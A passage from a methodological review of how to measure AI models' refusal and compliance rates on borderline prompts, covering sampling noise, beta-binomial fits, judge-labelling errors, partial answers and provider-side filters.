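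The 92.5% agreement also depends a lot on easy prompts. For 68% of prompts, all twenty labels were the same, so a single response couldn't disagree with the majority. The 7.5% disagreement comes entirely from the other 32%, where a single response's label differs from the majority about 23% of the time. A benchmark with fewer clear-cut prompts would need more responses per prompt to reach the same agreement.

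The majority label is an estimate. If a model complies with a prompt 40% of the time, refusal is the more likely response, but a set of twenty responses will contain a majority of compliances 13% of the time and split evenly another 12%. A second set of twenty could easily give a different "true" label.

The overlap between the sample and the full set further inflates agreement. For a prompt with a true rate of 50%, ignoring partial answers, one response would match the majority of a separate set half the time. If the set includes that response, the match rate rises to 59% for a set of twenty and 69% for a set of five. The 100% figures in the table are the extreme case, where the sample is the full set. Larsen's percentages therefore somewhat overstate how well a few responses would predict a fresh set, especially at a single temperature. The overlap makes no difference for the many prompts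 that the model always refuses.

### Regression to the mean

When a researcher selects prompts because their responses were mixed, a fresh sample will usually look less mixed, an effect called regression to the mean. In the example of 1,000 prompts, the 138 or so that look mixed have an average observed compliance rate of 31% but an average true rate of only 18%. Most of them have a true rate of 2% and happened to get one compliance in five responses, an observed rate of 20%, which is unlikely to happen again in the next sample.

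This happened in Jordan's main test on benchmark prompts, which used 399 prompt-model pairs selected for their mixed responses. Their average compliance rate fell from 42.3% in those responses to 23.1% when Jordan sent the same prompts again.

Part of that fall comes from a change in scoring. During selection, Jordan ignored responses on which the two judges disagreed, but in the new run they counted as non-compliance. The judges disagreed on 18.3% of the new responses, and leaving these out would raise the new rate to about 28%. Selection also accepted any non-refusal, including a partial answer, which may explain a little more of the fall. The drop from 42% to 28% is still large, as we should expect if many of the selected prompts had low true compliance rates.

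The ten-response follow-up on Claude Haiku 4.5 fits this reading. One group of previously mixed prompts averaged 16.4% compliance, even though each prompt had needed at least one non-refusal in four responses to enter the group, an observed rate of at least 25%.

How far to correct for this depends on what we assume about the other prompts. Jordan estimated that about 187 of 265 selected pairs, or 70%, would look mixed again in a fresh set of responses, assuming that all true rates from 0% to 100% were equally likely before any responses were collected. On that assumption, one compliance in four gives an estimated rate of (1 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 33%, which is higher than the 25% observed. If most prompts have rates near zero, the estimate should be below 25%, and fewer than 187 pairs would look mixed again. Jordan also points out that the fresh rates fell further than this assumption allows.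 A better correction requires an estimate of how true rates are spread across all the prompts.

Whichever correction they use, researchers studying borderline prompts should choose the prompts with one set of responses and measure them with another, as Jordan did.

### When responses are not independent

The calculations so far treat every response as a separate draw with the same p. As Broadwater warns, correlated responses make error estimates too small. If the outcomes of any two responses to a prompt have correlation c, then n responses are worth only

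n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, twenty responses are worth about seven, and no number of responses is worth more than ten.

**Identical responses.** In Jordan's main experiment, 68.9% of GPT-5.6 sol's sets of repeated responses contained at least one word-for-word duplicate, perhaps because its default settings are nearly deterministic. If so, the responses may still be independent, since separate draws often match when there is little randomness. The true compliance rate under those settings would then be close to 0% or 100% for most prompts. But if the provider reused a seed or a stored answer, ten identical refusals would count as a single draw, and the Wilson interval for the compliance rate after one refusal runs from 0% to 79%. We can't distinguish these cases from identical text alone.

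Even with greedy decoding (temperature 0), rounding differences can change the outcome when two tokens are almost tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran four models on twelve combinations of graphics processor, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a set of maths problems varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format, but did not vary in a more precise 32-bit format. The two models without reasoning traces varied by less than 2 points on the same problems. Long traces give small differences more chances to change a token, after which the rest of the text can diverge.

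*LLM-42* (2026) and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also attribute changes in greedy output to rounding and the way servers batch requests.

Most of this variation probably comes too late in a response to affect whether the model refuses. Thinking Machines sent Qwen3-235B one harmless question 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses, but all 1,000 shared their first 102 tokens. A refusal is usually clear well before that point. When they switched to software that adds numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

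*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how batch conditions affect safety tests by comparing greedy responses to the same prompts under different conditions. The three models tested had 1 to 3 billion parameters. The automatically assigned labels differed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons. A single reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and accepted only 17 as real, which lowered the estimate to about 0.16%. Across 15 models, the rate ranged from 0% to 2.39%, though without the same manual check. Kadadekar also reran 55 of the changed cases. Labels changed in 22 of them with standard software and in none with software that kept the order of additions fixed.

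Larsen's greedy runs gave a much higher figure, with labels changing for 7.8% of prompts, partly because Larsen compared five responses at once rather than two. If one of the five responses gets a different label from the rest, only four of the ten possible pairs disagree. Measured by pairs, Larsen's figure would be roughly 4%. The third label for partial answers and a less consistent judge probably explain some of the remaining gap.

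Numerical variation is a particular problem for the independence of samples because requests sent close together may share server conditions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that fixing the seed controls the random draws but not these conditions. Suppose a model refuses a nearly tied prompt when the server is quiet, as it is at night, and complies when the server is busy. Twenty requests sent at night would all get refusals, even if the compliance rate over a whole day were 50%. Spreading the requests over several days would help, but it would also give the provider more time to change the model.

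**Pooling temperatures.** Larsen's twenty responses per prompt come from the same five seeds at each of four temperatures, so they are not independent draws at one p. Five of them are greedy, and for Llama 3.1 8B those five were identical for 73% of prompts, so they often add little more than one would. If the software restarts its random-number generator from the seed each time, responses with the same seed at neighbouring temperatures also use the same random numbers and are more likely to match.

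Differences between temperatures distort the error in the opposite direction. If responses are independent and the four true rates have mean p̄ and variance V, the variance of the pooled rate is (p̄(1 − p̄) − V)/n, which is smaller than the binomial formula gives for p̄. The pooled rate can therefore be quite precise without describing any setting that anyone would use. If a model always refuses a prompt at the two lower temperatures and always complies at the two higher ones, its twenty responses will always split ten to ten. The Wilson interval of 30% to 70% then excludes the true rate at every temperature.

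## Recovering the spread of true rates across prompts

A gradual boundary and a sharp switch would produce different numbers of prompts with mid-range compliance rates. To compare the two explanations, researchers need the spread of true rates across a set of prompts, but sampling noise distorts this spread in a histogram of observed rates. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of complying each time it responds to any prompt. With five responses per prompt, about 3% of prompts get no compliances, 16% get one and 31% get two, with the same percentages for five, four and three compliances respectively. The observed rates therefore range from 0% to 100%, even though every prompt has the same true rate.

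*A deconvolution path for mixtures* (2015) describes deconvolution as inverting such a blur to recover the hidden values. For repeated responses, we know the blur exactly because the counts from a prompt with true rate p follow a binomial distribution. Even so, we can't recover some features of the spread.

### What n responses per prompt can identify

The limit depends on the moments of the spread. The jth moment is the average of pʲ over all prompts, which is also the chance that j responses to a randomly chosen prompt all comply. If a prompt has k compliances in n responses, the share of its sets of j responses that contain only compliances is

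C(k, j) / C(n, j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. Averaging this share over prompts gives an unbiased estimate of the jth moment, but only for j up to n. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, point out that the counts contain no information about the higher moments.

Sampling one response per prompt gives only the first moment, the overall compliance rate. This can't distinguish the explanations, since the hypothetical models A and B from earlier both comply 50% of the time.

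With two responses per prompt, we can also estimate the second moment of the true rates, and therefore their variance, which is enough to distinguish extreme cases. Tian and colleagues give the example of flipping many coins twice each. If about a quarter land heads both times, a quarter land tails both times and half land one of each, then nearly all the coins must be close to fair, because any real variation between them would produce more matching pairs. Model A would produce this pattern, while Model B would produce no mixed pairs.

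Between these extremes, two responses leave a lot open. Suppose a third of prompts get two compliances, a third get two refusals and a third get one of each. At least three spreads predict exactly these results:

- true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%;
- half the prompts at 21% and half at 79%;
- a sixth at 0%, a sixth at 100% and two-thirds at 50%.

In the second case no prompt is near 50%, while in the third most prompts are exactly there.

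Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the problem persists for any fixed n. One of their constructions pairs an even spread with a set of isolated rates that produces the same distribution of counts. For ten responses per prompt, six rates are enough: 3.4%, 16.9%, 38.1%, 61.9%, 83.1% and 96.6%, with 8.6%, 18.0% and 23.4% of prompts at the first three and the same shares in reverse order at the other three. Every count from 0 to 10 is equally likely under both spreads, yet 60% of prompts have mid-range rates under the even spread and only 47% under the other. Adding a million more prompts with ten responses each would make the estimated share of each count more precise but would not distinguish the two spreads. More responses per prompt would identify further moments of the distribution of rates.

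One exception is when two responses to the same prompt never disagree. Every prompt must then have a rate of exactly 0% or 100%, so only one spread is possible. Singh and Singh treat such cases separately and also show that some count patterns nearly determine the spread. A real dataset can only approach the case of no disagreement, because even if all the observed responses match, a finite set of prompts could include a few with rates in between that happened to give matching answers.

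The limit also sets a minimum worst-case error for any recovery method. Researchers often measure that error by the earth mover's distance, the average distance rates must move to turn one spread into another. If every true rate is 50%, an estimate that puts them all at 45% is off by 5 percentage points, and one that puts half at 0% and half at 100% is off by 50. Tian and colleagues prove that, for every method, some spread produces an expected error above 1/(4n), which is 5 points for n = 5 responses per prompt and 2.5 points for n = 10. The raw histogram's error can be much larger, averaging about 12 points with ten responses per prompt when every true rate is 50%.

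### Subtracting the noise from the variance

With n ≥ 2 responses per prompt, a researcher can estimate the variance of the true rates, Var(p), without assuming a shape for their distribution. If the responses are independent, the variance of the observed rates is Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n, the same two parts as in the earlier formula for benchmark design. To estimate the second part, which is noise, the researcher computes r(1 − r)/(n − 1) for each prompt, where r is its observed rate, and averages over prompts. Subtracting this average from the variance of the observed rates gives an estimate of Var(p).

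Jordan did this kind of subtraction in an experiment on how much a request's compliance rate changed when the model had first refused a larger version of it. The experiment used 60 requests, nine production models and ten responses per request in each condition. On eight of the models, 74% to 95% of the variance in these effects was real, and the true effects had standard deviations of 25 to 36 percentage points. On the ninth, Gemini 3 Flash, the true standard deviation was only 7 points.

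These figures show that the effect of the earlier refusal really does differ between requests, but not how the compliance rates are spread. A 40-point effect could move a request's compliance rate from 0% to 40% or from 30% to 70%, and the variance of the effects would be the same.

### The beta-binomial model

To go beyond the variance with few responses per prompt, researchers usually assume that the true rates follow a particular family of curves. The usual choice is the beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, α and β, and the density

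f(p) = p^(α − 1) (1 − p)^(β − 1) / B(α, β).

B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The mean rate is α/(α + β). Combining this spread with binomial noise gives the beta-binomial model, in which a randomly chosen prompt gets k compliances in n responses with probability

P(k) = C(n, k) B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β).

The parameters determine the shape of the spread.

| Parameters | Spread of true rates |
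|---|---|
| Both above 1 | One hump somewhere between 0% and 100% |
| Both equal to 1 | Flat |
| Both below 1 | U shape, with peaks at 0% and 100% |
| α below 1, β at least 1 | Highest at 0%, falling steadily towards 100% |

Models A and B are the two limits of this family when α and β are equal. As both grow, the hump narrows until every prompt has a rate of 50%, and as both shrink towards zero, the U steepens until half the prompts are at 0% and half at 100%.

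A quick way to fit the beta distribution is to match its mean and variance to the mean μ and variance V of the true rates, which requires α + β = μ(1 − μ)/V − 1. Maximum likelihood instead chooses the parameters that make the full set of counts most probable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, recommend fitting the counts directly. They criticise an earlier method that sorted observed rates into bins and fitted a beta curve to the bins. When they simulated 10,000 problems with evenly spread true rates and 100 attempts each, the binned fit put too much weight near zero, while the beta-binomial fit came much closer to the true, even distribution.

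A fitted spread also improves the estimate for each prompt. Efron (2014), in *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation*, describes the general approach, empirical Bayes, as learning the prior distribution from many parallel experiments. If the spread is a beta distribution with parameters α and β, the best estimate for a prompt with k compliances in n responses is (k + α)/(n + α + β). When α and β are both 2, one compliance in ten gives an estimate of 21%, well above the observed 10%. When both are 0.15, it gives 11%. This estimate corrects for regression to the mean in Jordan's mixed prompts. Jordan's assumption that all rates are equally likely is the case where α and β are both 1.

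### A worked example

Suppose a researcher sends 200 prompts to a model ten times each. The table gives invented results, followed by the number of prompts expected at each refusal count under three different spreads of true refusal rates. The first spread is a beta curve with one hump (α = β = 2), and the second is a U-shaped beta curve (α = β = 0.15). In the third, 63 prompts have a rate of exactly 0%, 63 have a rate of exactly 100%, and the other 74 have rates spread evenly in between.

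| Compliances in 10 | Prompts observed | One hump | U shape | Fixed ends plus remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 7.7 | 68.4 | 69.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 24.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 25.2 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| 6 | 5 | 24.5 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| 7 | 7 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| 8 | 6 | 18.9 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 6.7 |
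| 10 | 68 | 7.7 | 68.4 | 69.7 |

The single hump fits the data badly. If it were right, we would expect about 15 prompts at the two ends combined, but there are 140. Flattening the hump completely would raise the expected number only to 36.

The other two spreads both fit well. The observed counts are about twice as probable under the U shape as under the third spread, which is far too small a difference to choose between them. The share of prompts with mid-range true rates is also similar, at 17% under the U shape and 22% under the third spread.

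The third spread and the U shape differ at rates near 0% and 100%. Under the third spread, the model always complies with or always refuses 126 of the prompts. Under the U shape, there are no such prompts, and many of those that drew ten identical responses have rates such as 0.5% or 99%. Collecting more responses per prompt would distinguish the two. With 100 responses per prompt, we would expect about 104 mixed prompts under the U shape and about 73 under the third spread.

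Singh and Singh measured how large this uncertainty about the ends can be, using public records of 10,000 attempts at each of several hundred maths and programming problems. They worked out what a test with 16 attempts per problem could establish, even with unlimited problems. For four combinations of model and benchmark, they calculated the average chance of failing 1,000 times in a row. The highest value compatible with the 16-attempt counts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the combination. For refusals, this means a modest number of responses per prompt can show roughly how many prompts have intermediate refusal rates, while leaving open whether the model always makes the same choice on each of the others or only almost always.

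Larsen's published totals allow a rough fit to real refusals. With partial answers counted as refusals, about 87% of prompt-model pairs had no compliances in twenty responses, and about 1.6% had twenty. A beta distribution with α near 0.025 and β near 0.4 reproduces both figures. It predicts that 4.3% of pairs would have between 5 and 15 compliances, and the actual share was about 4.8%.

The fit did not use that middle figure, so the agreement is encouraging. A single lopsided U-shaped curve, with a tall peak at 0% and a small one at 100%, accounts for the figure without a separate cluster of prompts with intermediate rates. But these totals pool four models and four temperatures, so the curve may not describe any one model at any one temperature.

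### When one beta curve is not enough

A beta curve can have peaks at the two ends or a single hump between them, but it can't have two humps away from the ends. Suppose half the prompts have a true rate of 30% and half have 70%. The beta curve with the same mean and variance has both parameters at about 2.6, which gives a single hump centred on 50%, where there are no prompts. A beta curve can therefore fit the mean and variance well and still misrepresent how many prompts have rates near the middle.

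The curve also always extends from 0% to 100%. This caused a problem for Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), which studied repeated attempts at maths problems and at getting models to comply with harmful prompts. In most of their data the highest success rate was far below 100%, sometimes 1% or 10%, and a similar two-parameter curve fitted poorly until they added a third parameter for the maximum. Kazdan and colleagues later found that the extra parameter did not improve predictions when they fitted the beta-binomial model directly to counts.

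A more flexible option is to add several beta curves together. In a mixture of H curves, curve h has its own parameters and a weight w_h, and the weights sum to 1:

f(p) = Σ w_h Beta(p; α_h, β_h).

Two narrow curves could represent the groups at 30% and 70%, and a U-shaped curve plus a hump could represent mostly settled prompts with an undecided cluster. But H curves have 3H − 1 parameters, and *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) notes that n responses per prompt can identify at most n parameters. Two curves therefore need at least five responses per prompt, and three need at least eight. Jordan's four new responses per prompt would be too few to fit two curves.

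Tironi and colleagues fitted these mixtures to 104 combinations of model and reasoning benchmark, with 80 recorded attempts per question. They chose the number of curves with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. A single curve scored best in 95% of fits.

The number of curves selected depends on the amount of data, so this doesn't show that one curve is usually correct. On the largest benchmark, with 3,600 questions, every fit to five attempts per question selected one curve, but with 35 or more attempts, three-quarters of fits selected at least two. Most of the other benchmarks had only 30 or so questions, probably too few to justify a second curve. Modelling the spread is still worthwhile. From five attempts per question on the large benchmark, the fitted curves predicted results over 60 attempts with an average error of 1.4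 percentage points. Treating each observed rate as the true one gave an average error of 13.7 points.

Nonparametric deconvolution doesn't assume that the spread belongs to a particular family of distributions. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) search all possible spreads for one that makes the observed counts most probable. They prove that with many prompts and a small number of responses, n, to each, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, about as fast as any method can achieve. The raw histogram's error shrinks only as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many responses.

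The moment limit still applies. As Vinayak and colleagues note, many different spreads can tie for the best fit, so the one the software returns may have isolated spikes where the true spread is smooth. *Exact confidence intervals for the mixing distribution from binomial mixture distribution samples* (2023) offers a way to put intervals around the spread, which is safer than interpreting each bump in a single fitted curve. For a claim about refusals, the useful result would be a range for the share of prompts with true refusal rates between 20% and 80%.

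### Tests for one hump or two

A researcher might check whether prompts form two groups by applying a standard test of unimodality to the observed rates, k/n. The best known is Hartigan's dip test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of the closest single-humped distribution. A large gap is evidence of more than one hump. However, using the raw rates can make the test detect multiple humps when the true rates have only one, or miss them when the true rates have several.

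Binomial noise can hide real humps in the distribution of true rates. Suppose half of 200 prompts have a true compliance rate of 30% and the other half have a rate of 70%. With five responses per prompt, the expected numbers of prompts with 0 to 5 compliances are 17, 39, 44, 44, 39 and 17, which form a single broad hump. With ten responses, there are two low peaks of about 28 prompts each, at 3 and 7 compliances, but about 21 prompts fall at 5, and chance variation could easily hide a dip that shallow. With twenty responses, there are about 19 prompts at each peak and about 6 at the centre, so the two groups become visible.

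The test can also find humps that do not exist. It assumes that the data can take any value, but ten responses per prompt allow only eleven observed rates, and the gaps between them look like valleys. If the true rates are spread evenly, each of the eleven values gets about 9% of prompts, and the cumulative distribution rises in steps. Even the best-fitting single-humped curve differs from those steps by about 4.5 percentage points, however many prompts there are. With continuous data from 1,000 prompts, chance alone rarely produces a difference above 2 points, so the test would reject a single hump even though the true rates are evenly spread.

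Vinayak and colleagues mention testing for several humps as one use for a recovered spread. Testing the recovered spread avoids the worst of these problems. A researcher can find the single-humped spread that best fits the counts, simulate many sets of counts from it with the same n, and check how often a simulated set fits as badly as the real one. The comparison then accounts for both the noise and the gaps. The null hypothesis also needs care. A spread that is highest at 0% and falls all the way to 100% has only one peak, so rejecting a hump at 50% does not show that there are two groups.

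### The same U shape in code generation

Language models also produce polarised results on tasks unrelated to refusal. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, a revised version of a June 2026 paper, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. Each model attempted every problem five times with each of two prompts, mostly at a temperature of 0.3. Programs were graded with the site's own test suite, so the results did not depend on a judge model's reading of the response.

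With the more detailed prompt, models passed all five attempts or failed all five on an average of 79.7% of problems, with a range of 64.6% to 94.9% across models. If true pass rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the expected figure would be 33%.

The fitted beta distributions had α between 0.01 and 0.56 and β between 0.03 and 0.24. Both parameters were always below 1, so every distribution is U-shaped, but their steepness varies widely.

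| Model | Overall pass rate | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Turbo | 34.7% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.3% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.2% | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was the least consistent of the 16 models across attempts. Taken at face value, its fitted curve gives about 26% of problems a rate between 20% and 80%, compared with only about 2% for Qwen-Turbo. A U-shaped distribution can therefore still have a substantial share of problems in the middle, and calling it "polarised" doesn't show how large that share is.

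The fits are weaker evidence than the raw counts. Zhou and colleagues chose α and β to match the mean and variance, and any beta curve with a variance that large must be U-shaped, so the fit would have looked much the same even if some problems had formed a small hump near 50%. They also warn that parameters this close to zero are sensitive to small errors in the variance. When they fitted the curve to half the problems and predicted how many of the other half a model would pass five times out of five, the average error was 7.9 percentage points. Using the observed share from the first half as the prediction gave an average error of 7.7 points.

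Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the polarisation to the choice of problems, since a benchmark with more problems of middling difficulty would produce more mixed results. They also expect a higher temperature to make the attempts less consistent. Both points apply equally to refusals, as Larsen's copyright prompts and comparison of temperatures showed. But a model that fails a programming problem five times has still tried to solve it, so polarised rates can arise without any choice between complying and refusing. This limits what we can infer from a U-shaped spread of compliance rates about how models make that choice.

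## How grading creates or hides a middle

The methods for recovering true rates correct for small samples, but they assume that every label is right. That assumption is reasonable for programming problems, because a test suite determines whether each program passes. Refusals are harder to grade. A judge may mislabel a response, the labels may not include a category for partial answers, and a refusal may come from a filter rather than from the model. Each of these problems can create false mid-range refusal rates or hide real ones.

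### Errors by the judge

Suppose a judge mistakes a refusal for compliance with probability e, and compliance for a refusal equally often. A prompt with true compliance rate p then has an expected observed rate of

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

If a grader randomly mislabels a fraction e of responses, the observed compliance rate is e for a prompt the model always refuses and 1 − e for one it always complies with. These errors pull every rate towards 50%. With e at 5%, a prompt that the model always refuses will probably look mixed after twenty responses, but it has only about a 0.3% chance of getting five or more apparent compliances, so small random errors rarely make such a prompt look mid-range.

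The two kinds of error are seldom equally common. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. A judge with those error rates would give a prompt that the model always refuses an observed compliance rate of 30%, well inside the mid-range. If e₀ is the chance of mistaking a refusal for compliance, e₁ the chance of the opposite mistake and r the observed rate, the corrected rate is

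(r − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

This works for an average over many prompts but can badly mislead for a single prompt, because some responses are much harder to label than others.

A low average error rate doesn't rule out grading as the source of a small middle, because the errors may be concentrated on a few prompts. For example, a model might refuse 1,000 prompts every time, with 20 responses to each, while the judge mislabels 2% of all responses. If the errors are spread evenly, about a third of the prompts look mixed, but practically none get five or more apparent compliances. If the errors all fall on 40 prompts where the refusals include some general information, and the judge labels those responses more or less at random, nearly all 40 appear to have mid-range compliance rates. That is 4% of the prompts, not far from the 5% or so in Larsen's data.

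Larsen had two judge models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku, label the same 35,005 responses from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The judges agreed on 89.1% of the responses. Since both labelled most responses as refusals, they would have agreed on about 71% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62.

Most of that agreement was about refusals. Of the 3,453 responses that at least one judge labelled as full compliance, both judges gave that label to only 1,417, or 41%. Haiku found full compliance in 940 responses that the Llama judge called refusals, while the reverse happened six times. The judges evidently used different thresholds for compliance, and averaging over more responses would not remove that difference.

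Larsen also recounted the label changes using only responses on which the judges agreed. The share of prompts whose label ever changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen rightly warns against treating this 9.3-point difference as judge noise. If a model refuses a prompt seventeen times and gives three half-answers that divide the judges, dropping those three makes the model look perfectly consistent when it was not. Dropping responses also leaves fewer chances for a label to differ. The filter does not remove errors that both judges make.

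A cleaner test is whether a judge gives different labels to identical text. Among prompts for which all five greedy responses matched exactly, Haiku gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 from Llama and 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5. If the same rates held for the remaining prompts, the judge alone would account for about 51 of Qwen's 81 label changes at temperature 0, but only one or two of Llama's 45 or so. This extrapolation is rough, since responses that vary may be easier or harder to grade than those that don't, but it suggests that the judge could be causing much of Qwen's apparent inconsistency at temperature 0. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably made its labels less consistent.

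Jordan's count of mixed prompts depends even more on grading. GPT-5.6 sol's share of mixed prompts is only 1.9% in the main count, but it could be anywhere from 1.1% to 29.1% under other defensible ways of counting disputed labels. The main count includes 9 mixed prompts for this model and excludes 106 whose labels were disputed, so the result depends mostly on what one assumes about the excluded prompts.

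Judges seem to disagree more often where the model is inconsistent. In Jordan's main experiment, the two judges agreed 96.8% to 99.7% of the time, depending on the model, about whether it had complied. On benchmark prompts selected for their mixed responses, they agreed only 85.0% to 94.1% of the time. Part of the gap may come from the requests, because the main experiment asked for a single opinion, which is easy to grade.

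Human labels are a useful check but don't settle every dispute. Jordan labelled 100 responses by hand, mostly of kinds likely to cause errors. The judges had agreed with each other on 89 of these, and Jordan agreed with them on 81 of the 89. The judges had labelled seven of the other eight as refusals or partial answers, but Jordan labelled them as compliance. Errors like these make a model that always complies look as if it sometimes refuses.

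Two people may also disagree. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which grades whether models hold their position or give way when challenged, found that its judge and human readers disagreed mostly about partial cases. On the simpler two-way question, kappa was 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469 between the judge and a person. At that level of agreement, some responses counted as errors have no settled label.

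Matching stock phrases such as "I can't help" avoids disputes between judges but makes other mistakes. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of prompts by phrase matching but 20.9% according to the judges, because the model often opens with a refusal and then answers. Claude Opus 5 words its refusals more conversationally, and its refusal rate was 7.0% by phrase matching but 11.5% according to the judges.

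### Half-answers

A model can also consistently give a response that is neither a refusal nor full help. For instance, when asked whether a contract is valid, it might explain the general rules every time without saying whether this contract meets them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, define partial compliance as general information without actionable detail. The nine models they examined rarely responded this way and mostly refused outright, with or without an explanation.

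Some developers now train models to give partial answers instead of only complying or refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI replaced a two-way choice between complying and refusing with a reward for being as helpful as safety allows. Compared with an earlier model, GPT-5 gave fewer hard refusals and more partial answers that leave out actionable detail. For a model trained this way, a partial answer to a borderline request may be the intended behaviour.

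If a model gives the same half-answer twenty times, its compliance rate is 0% when partial answers count as refusals and 100% when they count as compliance. If a judge has to choose between the two labels and can't do so consistently, the rate could be near 50%, even though the model never varied. Giving half marks for partial answers, as Broadwater did, produces an average of 0.5, the same as for an even split between refusals and full answers.

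The clearest example of a consistent half-answer comes from requests that were not harmful. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, asked six models to answer questions and explain their reasoning. GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 items, which the other five models never did. Each item had only one response, but a model choosing at random would be unlikely to respond the same way to 99 of 100 requests. The six models also judged the responses. They agreed closely on whether a model had resisted an instruction to keep its values out of its reasoning (kappa 0.90), but much less on which of three kinds of compliance it had shown (0.41).

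Partial answers are common in some areas. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) put 141 protein-design prompts to 19 models, five times each. On the 47 prompts about the most dangerous biological targets, 64.3% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's responses were partial answers and 16.2% complied in full. Its compliance rate is therefore 16% or 81%, depending on whether partial answers count as compliance. Nine of the 18 frontier models refused fewer than half of these prompts but gave partial answers at least 10% of the time.

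These are averages over prompts, so they don't directly show whether a model gives a partial answer to the same prompt each time. But at least 19 of the 47 prompts must have drawn partial answers from Gemini in most of their five responses. Gemini gave 151 partial answers in total, and if only 18 prompts had drawn three or more, the total could have been at most 148 (18 × 5 + 29 × 2).

The definition of a refusal makes a large difference to the measured refusal rate. One part of *RefusalBench* counts direct refusals and non-responses as "strict" refusals, while another counts direct and indirect refusals. Gemini's refusal rate is 9.0% under the first definition and 17.0% under the second.

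In *DeflectBench*, Kanke (2026) found a similar pattern after asking four models to deflect claims with a rhetorical fallacy, such as a personal attack on whoever made the claim. A response counted as a soft refusal if it contained the fallacy but added disclaimers that substantially weakened it. Claude Opus 4.7 gave soft refusals in 24.6% of responses. When the prompt let it choose among three fallacies, it gave a soft refusal 75.5% of the time and refused outright 0.8% of the time. Its compliance rate on those prompts is about 99% if soft refusals count as compliance and 24% if they don't.

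Kanke's two judges agreed almost perfectly on outright refusals, with a kappa of 0.97, but kappa for soft refusals was only 0.45. Kappa tends to be low for rare labels, and the judges agreed on 94.7% of responses. But the 5.3% they disagreed on is about as large as the share they labelled soft refusals, so the soft-refusal rates are much less certain than the refusal rates.

In Larsen's data, 24.9% of prompts changed label at least once when there were three labels. That share fell to 17.8% when partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals. Together, these figures show which labels the changing prompts drew. For example, a prompt that drew only refusals and partial answers stops changing when partial answers count as refusals, so such prompts make up 24.9% − 11.4%, or 13.5%, of all prompts.

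| Labels drawn in twenty responses | Share of all prompts |
|---|---|
| Refusals and partial answers only | 13.5% |
| Partial answers and full compliance only | 7.1% |
| At least one refusal and one full compliance | 4.3% |

In more than half of the cases where the label changed, the model never fully complied. It gave both outright refusals and full compliances on only 4.3% of prompts, and on some of those, one of the two may have appeared just once in twenty responses. When partial answers count as refusals, 4.8% of prompts have between 5 and 15 compliances. Since this is more than 4.3%, the model must have never refused some of these apparently undecided prompts outright, and varied only in how much help it gave.

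### Filters outside the model

A refusal can come from the model itself, from a provider's classifier or, as Jordan notes, from a filter that removes the finished output. Classifier blocks made up half of Claude Opus 5's refusals overall and 73.7% of its refusals on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. Other models had far fewer blocks. GPT-5.6 sol had 146, and Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini had none from an input classifier.

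If the filter blocks a prompt with probability b, and the model complies with probability p when the prompt gets through, the user sees a compliance rate of (1 − b)p. A classifier with a fixed cutoff usually treats the same text the same way each time, so b is close to 0 or 1. As requests become more worrying, the rate the user sees can therefore drop abruptly to zero at the cutoff, even if the model's own rate would have declined gradually. Where b is 1, nobody outside the company can measure p.

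A shared filter may explain the most consistent behaviour in *RefusalBench*. Four Claude models refused every time on the most dangerous targets. Across all the prompts, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only 6 of 703 matched pairs of responses, although both ran at temperature 0.7. Two separately trained models could match that closely if both had very firm and similar boundaries, but a shared filter seems likelier. On a separate set of 15 clearly harmful prompts, all the Claude refusals were filter blocks. Weidener and colleagues attribute the Claude results to Anthropic's whole service rather than to the models alone.

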